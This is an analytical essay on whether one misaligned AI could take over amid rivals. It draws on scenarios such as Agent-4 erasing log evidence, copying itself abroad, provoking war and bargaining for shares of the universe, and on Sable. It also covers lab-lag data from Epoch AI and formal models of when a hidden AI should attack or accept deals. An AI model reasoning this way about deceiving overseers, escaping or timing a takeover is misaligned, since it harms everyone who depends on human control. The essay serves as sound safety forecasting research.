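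Deep-1 and Agent-4 both descend from Agent-2. DeepCent made Deep-1 from a copy of Agent-2 that Chinese hackers had stolen from OpenBrain earlier in the year, and OpenBrain built Agent-3 from Agent-2 before it produced Agent-4. Steven treats Deep-1 and Agent-4 as separate agents that have to bargain, and DeepCent's training may well have given Deep-1 different goals. Still, two AIs with a common ancestor might find it easier to understand each other than two that were developed separately.

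By early November, China has overtaken the United States. DeepCent's lag of more than six months was a fair estimate of how long it would need to catch up on its own, but not of how long it would take once the leading AI wanted it to catch up.

### Shut down in two countries

On 10 October somebody leaks the memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's instances share, so that they can't use it to communicate in secret. NeuroMorph and Elaris, which have been discussing a merger for months, go ahead with it. In his interview, Clymer expected AI companies to stay separate rather than merge, at least if progress was fast, because they have very different infrastructure and aren't set up to work together.

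The President then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. They spend a week reading each other's memories, setting each other tasks and looking for hidden intentions. Elara-3 concludes, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The human experts can't tell which to believe. In the end the White House decides it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every instance.

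This order is much easier to give because the United States has another AI only slightly behind. The country loses some speed but keeps most of its ability. If one company had dominated, the same order would have left the country without a comparable AI. An AI Futures Project reader thought the government would never destroy such a powerful weapon anyway, and would move it into a secret programme while telling the public it was gone.

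The Chinese company DeepCent also stops running Agent-4. Deep-2 persuades many of DeepCent's experts to doubt the American tests, but the company still worries about sabotage, and Deep-2 is now nearly as capable as Agent-4. DeepCent freezes all running copies of Agent-4 and keeps the weights. Before the freeze, Agent-4 copies itself to some crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world, so it now has the ally it wanted but not much computing power.

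Next, on 5 November, the AI publishes its weights wherever it can. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them resist. It doesn't mind who runs it, because it has learned to protect its goals from retraining and can refuse any task that would harm its plans.

The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that takes Agent-4 in. It also offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let inspectors search their data centres. Its closest allies accept, but more than a dozen other countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4, cautiously at first. Agent-4 helps criminal gangs with their attacks and then helps governments catch the gangs, which makes it look indispensable. As fear of war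 grows, several governments give it control of the targeting systems for their drones and missiles.

Like U3, Agent-4 gains by running in many countries and setting them against each other. But the United States has far more AI chips than all of Agent-4's host countries combined, and Elara-3 is using them to improve. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world and that they would soon lose their advantage if they waited, so they decide to provoke a wider conflict.

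On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that they might answer further AI progress with nuclear weapons. Elara-3 advises restraint, because it has worked out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind the threats and knows that they don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. Agent-4 and Deep-2 now doubt that they can start the world war they want, so they secretly offer Elara-3 a deal.

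### Dividing the universe

The deal leaves Earth to Elara-3, which also looks after 25% of the rest of the universe for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 gets another 25%. Deep-2, DeepCent's AI, gets the remaining 50%, although it began the year furthest behind. Its share is twice Agent-4's because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts.

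Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three-quarters of the universe, which is a large share for two AIs that would probably lose a war. Steven explains that Elara-3 dreads the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small, certain share to the risk of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect the United States to leave them behind anyway, so they have little to lose by fighting.

A rough calculation shows how much this explanation has to carry. Suppose the AIs' 10% estimate is right. If they value space in proportion to its amount, war is worth 0.10 to them, so any deal that gives them more than a tenth is better than fighting. The American side has a 90% chance of keeping everything. On the square-root rule from the example about nuclear monopoly, a quarter of the universe is worth $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ to it. Let $d$ be the fraction of victory's value that the war itself would destroy. The deal is better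 for the American side if

$$0.5 > 0.9\,(1 - d),$$

which means $d$ must be more than about 44%.

A war fought with engineered diseases could easily be that bad. People might also feel that a quarter of the universe is nearly as good as all of it, and then a less destructive war would be enough to justify the deal. But by the same figures, Agent-4 and Deep-2 should have preferred even a fifth of the universe to a war, which suggests that Elara-3 got poor terms. Kokotajlo had a related doubt, that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, though he also thought there might have been a world war.

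Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog found other problems with the bargain. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove to Elara-3 that they had the weapons they claimed, after working hard to hide them. Without proof, Elara-3 may think they are bluffing, but if they show where the weapons are, the United States can attack them first. The same reader asked why other countries would sign the public part of the agreement, and whether they would wonder what had made the United States give up its lead. Steven's answer, as far as he gives one, is that their leaders are frightened, trust the AIs advising them and see no alternative except war.

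The public part is an arms-control treaty that stops AI development. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about this part, but Elara-3 tells the White House the rest. To enforce both parts, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips. The special chips it needs will take nearly a year to make. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining processors, so that nobody can train a new model. They hope that hidden computers amount to less than 5% of the total.

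Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips by the end of 2028 and keeps the bargain over the following decades. Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for their shares of space, the Chinese government falls, and the United States leads a world government that has permanently lost three-quarters of the universe.

Steven concluded that each side has advantages. Elara-3 can tell the truth about itself, which is easier than keeping up a false story, and people who work out that it is aligned will give it their chips. Agent-4 can break laws and attack wherever attack is easier than defence, and it never has to ask permission. He thought that the American lead in chips decided a close contest, and that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won with more time.

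AIs might not be able to rely on a deal like this, and Steven didn't claim that they could. He wrote that the treaty might just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that he followed the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the sequence of crisis and grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs, where people play governments and companies. He also admitted that he hadn't thought carefully before about what two misaligned AIs would do if one country stole the other's AI.

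The result is hard to classify as a single-AI takeover. No misaligned AI rules the others, and an aligned one keeps Earth. But Consensus-1 stands above them all and can stop any of them from breaking the agreement, which comes close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Steven first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both had problems. He had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, but was still surprised that his ending came so close to that story's. He couldn't tell whether he had found something true about the world or had just run out of imagination.

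## Can one developer's AI get far enough ahead?

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the lag between the leading project and its nearest rival. A project can win alone if it finishes its takeoff before the rival's begins. A storyteller can choose both numbers, but no real AI has gone through a takeoff yet, so people have to argue about how long one would last. The lag is easier to study because companies release new models every few weeks and outsiders test them.

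### Small differences with large effects

In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend having a single AI win their story. They argue that two very similar systems can have very different effects, and their main example is a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.98 new neutrons on average, but explodes if each leads to 1.02. Starting from a million neutrons, 500 rounds leave about 40 in the first case and produce about 20 billion in the second.

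They suspect that a similar boundary separates today's AIs from one whose thinking "comes together" well enough to develop its own technologies. The first AI to cross it would leave behind rivals that had looked nearly as good the week before.

The example shows that a small difference can decide whether growth takes off, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. If each round produces 1.02 times as many neutrons as the last, the number doubles in 35 rounds. In a bomb, that takes less than a millionth of a second. If one round of AI development meant training a new model, and that took three months, doubling at the same rate would take almost nine years. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, ran just above the threshold, and its output doubled only about every two minutes, so his team had time to shut it down.

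A reactor at 0.98 also doesn't have to stay there, since its operators can add uranium. A company whose AI is just short of the boundary will probably cross it with the next model or the one after. So the threshold argument works only if the leader does something decisive before its rivals cross too.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give three examples of systems that pulled ahead of similar ones. The first is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was basically alone in its class. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. About a year later, a program from the Chinese company Tencent was beating top professionals too. That is a long lead by today's standards, but being the best Go player gave AlphaGo no way to stop Tencent.

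ChatGPT is weaker evidence, because Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, and chose not to release it. OpenAI was first partly because it was willing to release its own. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that several competitors had similar systems and others caught up later. ChatGPT's success also showed those competitors what people would pay for, which made them hurry. An AI that kept its abilities secret would at least avoid spurring its rivals in this way.

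The gap between humans and chimpanzees is the most serious of the three. Their brains have much the same parts, but only humans have built cities. Yudkowsky and Soares note that they don't mean there was a sharp break in evolution, since human society diverged from chimpanzee society slowly at first and then quickly. That leaves a long period in which several human species were roughly comparable. Neanderthals lived alongside modern humans for thousands of years before they disappeared. One human species did end up alone, which fits the single-winner story, but its closest rivals had a very long time to respond.

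Chimpanzees also had no way of catching up with humans, because they couldn't read human books or hire human engineers. Rival AI laboratories do both. Much of people's power comes from knowledge that earlier generations wrote down, and every large AI company trains its models on that knowledge.

A threshold can also have a more ordinary cause. Suppose breaking into a guarded network takes 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 99% a step, it will succeed in about 60% of attempts. Tests of single steps would show a modest improvement, but the AI could break into more than a hundred times as many networks. This seems a better reason than the comparison with chimpanzees to expect sudden changes in what AIs can do, although a rival's AI would change just as suddenly when it reached 99%.

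Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap their best guess but say their argument doesn't require it. They think humanity would also lose to a collection of AIs if companies improved their AIs at the same pace. But without a gap like this, it is hard to see how one AI could end up ruling alone.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, long before the book, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and argued that a single project could take a sharp lead. He thought an AI that could rewrite itself might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or less.

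Hanson also expected fast change. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from the same year, he suggested that machine intelligence might make the world economy double every week to every month, instead of about every 15 years as it did then. But he expected many firms to share in that growth by trading with each other, as they had after the spread of farming and industry.

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's idea on an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. Its founders might tell investors that this would soon let them overtake the whole economy, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe them. He compared the company to Douglas Engelbart's research group, which developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s, partly to make its own work more productive. The group changed how everyone used computers, but it didn't get far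 ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't changed his colleagues' brains, while an AI could improve its own intelligence.

They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly a vast number of separate pieces of knowledge, which no single project could collect. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how a mind should work might be enough. Today's language models partly support both views. They learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, as Hanson might have expected, but with one fairly simple method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Hanson was closer to right about rivals, because all the large companies have the writing and know the method.

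KatjaGrace asked her readers a similar question in 2014. People can invest money to get more money, yet investments grow steadily, so why expect intelligence to explode? A commenter named SilentCal answered that modern growth looks steady only from inside a modern economy, and would look explosive to someone from a premodern one. Another commenter suggested that intelligence might jump because the world would already own many times the hardware a new kind of AI needed. That could make a takeoff abrupt, though rivals would own some of the spare hardware.

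Christiano described a way for one company to gain power suddenly without a leap in its AI's abilities. If people abruptly realised that the capacity to do AI research was worth more than almost everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could suddenly have 90%. If they realised it gradually, investors would buy in or governments would intervene along the way. Christiano thought a sudden realisation fairly unlikely, and less likely the more openly people discussed what AI was worth.

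### Does Sable's extra hardware decide the matter?

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander contrasts a moderate view, in which many competing AIs gradually improve over years, with Yudkowsky and Soares's view, in which one AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He thinks they get from the first to the second by inventing "parallel scaling", the technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more machines. If they think such a technique is likely, he writes, they should argue for it, because that is their real disagreement with everyone else. Otherwise, he sees no reason to include it except to rig the story.

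Something like parallel scaling exists. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computing on each question, and it said that the Pro version of GPT-5 did some of this thinking in parallel. The research organisation Epoch AI scores both versions on its capabilities index, which rises by about 14 points a year. The Pro version was ahead by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Three points equals about 11 weeks of ordinary progress. That gain is real and may be growing, but it is far smaller than Sable's overnight gain. OpenAI's customers are not running one question on 200,000 GPUs, so the comparison can't rule out a much larger effect at that scale.

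Alexander may also overestimate the technique. Other companies with GPUs could try parallel scaling too once they heard about it, as Apex does in the fan fiction about Able. The technique favours one AI only if that AI can use its first successful night with it to hold the others back.

### A slow takeoff with one winner

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument treats AI progress as only a much faster Industrial Revolution, so it doesn't depend on whether there are thresholds. An army with the weapons of 1900 would have had an enormous advantage over one with the weapons of 1870. At 10 times the historical speed, those 30 years of progress would take three years, and at 100 times, less than four months. A lag that hardly matters today could then give the leader an advantage as large as the 1900 army's.

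For one developer's AI to get far enough ahead, its rivals' lag has to stay the same while everything else speeds up. But spying and imitation might speed up as well, as Bostrom cautioned about his second transition. If catching up also became 100 times faster, a four-month lag would shrink to little more than a day.

How much a project gains by hoarding its discoveries, as Kokotajlo proposed, depends on how large it is. If it makes a share $s$ of all discoveries and keeps them secret for $T$ years, while everyone else publishes, its lead over the rest of the world grows to

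$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,T.$$

After two years, a project that makes 10% of the discoveries would be less than three months ahead, while one that makes half of them would be two years ahead. The formula assumes that no secret leaks and that nobody finds the same thing independently, so real leads would be shorter. Hoarding therefore does little for one company among ten equals, but it greatly helps a company that is already as productive as all the others combined. An AI that did most of the world's AI research could put its owner in that position. Kokotajlo later had doubts about his argument, but this case seems hard to dismiss.

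### How far apart the companies are

Epoch AI's index is probably the best public record of who leads and by how much. Epoch combines many tests into one scale so that it can still compare models after the older tests become too easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

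Counting each new top model overstates how often the lead changes hands, because a company that replaces its own leading model with a better one keeps the lead. In Epoch's table, the top place passed from one company to another only five times between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI held it for about 94% of that period. Google took it twice and lost it within a month each time, and Anthropic took it in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

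Even so, OpenAI was never far ahead. The table below gives each company's best score at the start of August 2026 and converts the gap to months at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Company | Best-scoring model | Score | Points behind | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot, China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 months |
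| Alibaba, China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 8.1 | 7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 7 months |

The top scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so Anthropic may not have been ahead of OpenAI. GPT-5.5 Pro had also been on sale for nearly seven weeks when Claude Fable 5 came out.

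Other comparisons show similar lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It also estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. But the average gap in scores was 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at the usual rate of progress. Progress comes in jumps, so a conversion from points to months can easily be off by a few months.

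Reasoning models offer a recent test of the threshold argument. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI released the first widely used ones in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled since April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and linked this to the rise of reasoning models. They were therefore a good candidate for a method that could give one company a lead that others couldn't close. But in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first two reasoning models came out, DeepSeek released one that scored higher than both. OpenAI had a better model, o1, by then, but Google overtook it in March.

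### Seven weeks

A two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress at 14 or 15 points a year. An AI with that lead and no other advantage would have seven weeks to get from human level to a position nobody could challenge. Clymer's U3 needs about four months for its weapon alone, and Sable prepares for years. Gwern's Clippy and the fan fiction's Able would be fast enough.

If progress sped up tenfold and both companies kept to the same schedule, the follower would still be seven weeks behind, but the gap would grow to about 19 points, nearly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The leader would have a much larger advantage, but still only seven weeks to use it before the follower reached the same level.

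Results on a single test can look much more dramatic. Suppose one company's model scores 30% on a new set of puzzles, and six weeks later a competitor's model scores 60%.

A jump like this doesn't require a large change in general ability. Scores on most tests rise slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the maximum. If each index point raised the odds of success by a third, a model would need fewer than five points to go from 30% to 60%. For a takeover, though, a steep rise in one skill could matter more than average ability. An AI that suddenly became able to break into most of its rivals' computers would have seven weeks in which only it could do so.

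### What the figures leave out

Epoch AI can score only models that outsiders can use. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model a month earlier and the other six months earlier. Their scores would be equal, even though the second company would be about five months ahead in private. Google's best-scoring model in the table dates from February, which may reflect its release schedule more than what its researchers had in July. If a misaligned AI hid its abilities from its own developer, those abilities would not show up in any table either.

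A lead in test scores is also different from a lead in power. Two models with the same score differ greatly in power if one company can run ten times as many copies of its model. The better model may belong to a company that a government can close with one order, while a slightly worse model might already be writing code for half the world's banks.

A company can close the gap with the leader by getting a stolen copy of its AI, as DeepCent does with Agent-4 in the 2026 scenario. The company table would then show a closer race, even though one AI had gained ground by being at both companies. Anyone using the table to judge whether a single AI could win would draw the wrong conclusion.

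### How fast AI could improve itself

The neutron example has a counterpart in economics. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They describe a loop in which research effort makes training methods more efficient, more efficient methods produce better AIs, and better AIs add to research effort. Progress keeps accelerating if

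$$r \times c \times e > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at about 1. The term $c$ is how strongly efficiency raises Epoch's index. It is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The term $e$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research effort by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

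They made a rough estimate of the real figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had found no clear benefit from AI help with programming. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or 9% for each point. The whole loop then has a strength of about 0.6. It is like a reactor in which each neutron leads to 0.6 more. Every improvement brings further improvements, which together more than double its effect, and then the series dies out.

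This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gain. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But the estimate is an average, so it could understate recent gains. If one of the two doublings in Anthropic's fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Such an increase is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

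Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They called their estimates "very loose" and a first draft.

The acceleration might also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes with equal costs, and AI gets very good at improving only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before, and the acceleration would end there. New methods may also need larger training runs or more experiments before they produce gains. That would limit a clever AI at a small company and help a company that already owned more chips than its rivals.

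Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate how long a takeoff would last, but the research group Forethought has tried. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how much progress would speed up if AI took over AI research and improved the software while the supply of chips stayed the same. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten at about 20%.

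If AI did three years' work in one, a rival two months behind in time would be six months behind in technology. That is slightly less than the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023, and that gap has not allowed the United States to dictate to China. If AI did ten years' work in one, the same rival would be 20 months behind. In August 2026, that would have meant facing Claude Fable 5 with o1, the best model available in December 2024, which was almost 20 points lower. The faster case looks much more dangerous, though even a 20-month lead might not be enough against a rival with many more chips and an army.

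Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with only slightly different skills could end up with very different amounts of power. But they think AI is more likely, at first, to accelerate at narrow tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI might become very good at making training code more efficient and still be mediocre at planning a war or running a laboratory. Its owner would have an excellent AI researcher, and perhaps an excellent hacker, but Bostrom's AI needs to be better than everyone else combined at a much wider range of tasks.

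## Do rivals make a hidden AI act sooner?

A misaligned AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over has to judge when to act. If it waits, it can gather money, machines and trust, which make a takeover attempt more likely to succeed. But in the meantime its developer may replace it with a newer model, or a rival's AI may overtake it. Sotala's "desperate AIs" attack early because of such risks. How early an AI acts depends on how fast its chances of success improve and how soon it is likely to lose them.

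Training is another danger to an AI that waits. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that each round of training might change the AI's goal, if only by accident. To the AI, that would be about as bad as deletion, because the trained model would have a different goal. The post's guess is that this risk is larger than the yearly chance that a company abandons a model for some unrelated reason. An AI would face this risk even if its developer had no competitors. Rivals add the risk that somebody else's AI gets ahead, and push the developer to train its next model sooner.

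### Waiting for decades

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might be in no hurry to act. It could be functionally immortal, so it would lose little by waiting a few decades. Meanwhile it would make itself useful in power grids, telecommunications, finance, healthcare and supply chains, and nudge policy in its favor. People would hand over more and more essential decisions for convenience. By the time the AI acted openly, they would depend on it too much to resist.

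The argument assumes that the same AI keeps its position all that time, and that nobody builds a stronger one with different goals. Immortality doesn't help much, because a model's weights can sit in storage forever while the developer runs something newer. Users can also switch to a competitor. If a hospital network relies on one company's model in 2030 and moves to another's in 2032, the second AI benefits from the dependence the first spent two years building.

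Waiting therefore makes sense for an AI that has no serious rivals or can decide what its successors want. Sable overwrites the weights of Sable-mini to try to control what its successors want.

### When to move

Governments face a similar choice when they discover a secret way into another country's computers. Using it may reveal it, but if they wait, the target may fix the flaw first. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a simple mathematical model of this decision, in which a method is persistent if it is likely to stay secret while unused. Iliev explained in the University of Michigan's *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* that the less persistent a method is, the sooner its owner should use it.

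The AI's choice can be put in the same form, with invented numbers. Suppose the AI gets one attempt, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt at time $t$ succeeds. Each month there is also a risk $h$ that its developer replaces it or a rival overtakes it, in which case it gets nothing. The chance that it is still in the running at time $t$ is $e^{-ht}$, so it chooses the $t$ that maximizes

$$e^{-ht}\,p(t).$$

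Waiting pays as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each month than $h$. The AI moves when the two are equal:

$$\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)} = h.$$

If $p(t) = 1 - e^{-t/12}$, with $t$ in months, the AI's chance of success is zero at the start, 63% after a year and 86% after two. Its best time to act is $t = 12\ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{12h}\right)$. The rounded results are as follows.

| Monthly risk $h$ | When it moves | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Overall: never gets to try | Overall: tries and fails | Overall: wins |
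|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 months | 81% | 33% | 13% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 12 months | 63% | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 4 months | 29% | 57% | 31% | 13% |

Strong competition makes this AI much less likely to win, but more than doubles the chance that it tries and fails. Acting at four months with a 29% chance of success isn't rash, because the AI expects that it will soon have no chance of winning and it can't get better odds.

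A realistic value of $h$ is hard to pick. On Epoch AI's index, the median leading model kept first place for about seven weeks. If an AI lost everything when it lost first place, $h$ would be about 0.43, and the AI would move after two months with a 16% chance. That value of $h$ is surely too high, since customers keep using models that have fallen to second or third.

For Yampolskiy's AI, the chance of success has to keep rising for decades. Suppose it rises ten times more slowly, so that the AI needs ten years to reach 63%. The AI would wait 20 years only if the risk of losing its place were about 1.6% a *year*. At the table's lowest risk, 2% a month, it would act after three and a half years.

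Waiting makes sense in this model only because the odds improve. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) instead assumes that seizing control always works. Its AI earns a reward $r$ at every step and faces a fixed risk of shutdown, which it can end by seizing control at a one-time cost $C$. If the risk is 1% a step and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the one before, cooperating is worth about $50r$ and seizing control is worth $99r - C$. The AI therefore seizes control immediately if $C$ is below about $49r$, and otherwise never does.

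The odds can also get worse. A hidden AI may gather resources steadily, but if the defenders' AIs improve faster, $p$ falls. The hidden AI should then act at once because of these rivals, even if nobody is about to replace it.

### When losing still leaves something

An AI that loses the race might not lose everything. The winner might keep a bargain with it, or have goals close enough to its own that the result is tolerable. If the AI would still get a share $v$ of what victory was worth, the condition for moving becomes

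$$p'(t) = h\,(p(t) - v).$$

If a rival overtakes the AI, the AI now loses only the difference between $p$ and $v$, so it risks less by waiting. With $h = 0.2$ and $v = 0.25$, it waits almost eight months instead of four, and its attempt has a 47% chance of success instead of 29%.

A developer could also offer the AI a deal before it attacks. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which Buck co-wrote, explores this idea. In *Linkpost*, Buck (2025) suggested paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. He thought AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, but weaker ones might have no other good options.

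The model's results match his view of the weaker ones. An AI should accept any offer worth more to it than its best plan of attack. That plan is worth 54% of a complete victory with $h = 0.02$, but only 13% with $h = 0.2$, so an AI with strong rivals should accept a much smaller offer. It would still have to believe that the company would keep its promise. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, it would want at least 13% of the world, which is more than any company could promise, but an AI with modest wants might settle for very little.

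A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* objected to treating takeover as the obvious plan, arguing that people with unusual aims rarely try to conquer the world. They trade, campaign, or ask for legal rights, and an AI weaker than everyone else combined might do the same.

### Sable and Agent-4

At first, Sable benefits from waiting because it gains money and helpers every month. It sabotages other labs to try to lower $h$. By the table's figures, an AI that cut its monthly risk from 0.2 to 0.05 could wait a year instead of four months and would more than double its odds. But Sable can't reach the military labs, so some of the risk remains.

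The model explains why Sable stops waiting, but it doesn't fit the pandemic well, because Sable isn't staking everything on one attempt. It still needs people afterwards and spends about two more years preparing to do without them. Competition brings forward the pandemic, which is a step towards takeover, but the takeover is still years away. The dates are weak evidence because Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately slowed the story down.

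In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4's early trouble comes from its own developer, OpenBrain, and $h$ rises sharply when researchers there circulate their memo about it. An AI that could only attack would have to do so then, however low its chance of success. Agent-4 instead lets itself be stolen, which gives it a second place to run and lowers the risk again. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that escape could be easy for an AI even if takeover were quite difficult, so an AI under pressure may escape long before it is ready to attempt a takeover.

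Later, Agent-4 and Deep-2 provoke a crisis because their 10% chance of taking over is about to shrink. When the crisis doesn't lead to war, they settle for a deal that gives them shares of the universe. These shares correspond to $v$ in the model, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 still can't wait, because Elara-3 bargains only under threat and their threat would be much weaker in a few months. A share for the loser therefore makes an AI more patient only if the offer will still be available later.

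### Misjudging the moment

The model's AI knows its odds exactly, but a real one would have to estimate them and could hardly practise without giving itself away. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) named the resulting problem after a player in an online game who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning. Titotal wrote that a rogue AI "cannot just wait around forever", since people might discover it or another AI might destroy it. If many AIs are waiting, the first to attack will be the one that most overestimates its odds.

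titotal simulated a thousand hidden AIs, each guessing how many years of preparation it needed for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer was ten, and the guesses averaged ten with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs it came after about 7.5. If each AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, the chance that none of them attacks early is

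$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which is one in eight for three AIs and about one in a thousand for ten.

In another simulation, developers released better AIs over five years. The later ones needed less time to prepare an attack and estimated that time more accurately. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, before developers released the AIs that could have planned properly, and it came from an early model that underestimated the time it needed by 7.6 years.

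These results depend on the AIs making separate mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same guess, so they would count as one AI in the simulation. The number of separately trained models matters most, and competition increases it. titotal also considered that some AIs might be very cautious and wait until they were 99.999% sure, but one reckless AI would be enough for an early attack.

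People disagree about how reckless such an AI would be. One commenter under *Can the AI afford to wait?* expected any AI with more than about a 5% chance of taking over to behave quite rationally. Another replied that an AI could understand the world very well and still be bad at weighing its present goals against those of its future selves, because training might never have tested it on that.

Carlsmith's report, however, contains an argument that severe competition might produce fewer hidden AIs, as well as more failures among those that remain. A model hides its aims during training because it hopes to act on them later. If competition means that later attempt would probably fail, hiding is less worthwhile, especially for a model that also cares about other things.

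### After a failed attempt

titotal expected even a clumsy attack to cause a fierce reaction. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades, and Chernobyl held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. An AI that deliberately killed people might lead governments to ban its successors. Other hidden AIs might see the crackdown coming and attack at once, which would expose them too.

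Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. They write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", so a failed attack would come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used an AI to make a disease, AI companies might ask for permission to hurry ahead with an AI that defends against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID. Many experts thought the virus might have leaked from a laboratory, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unhindered in August 2025. They accept that a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians who already wanted a ban were ready to use the disaster to get it.

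*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old expectation that a takeover would come without warning looks weaker now that AIs have such uneven abilities and takeoff may be slow. The timing model supports this for AIs with strong rivals. But an AI with a 29% chance of taking over the world could kill enormous numbers of people even if its attempt failed.

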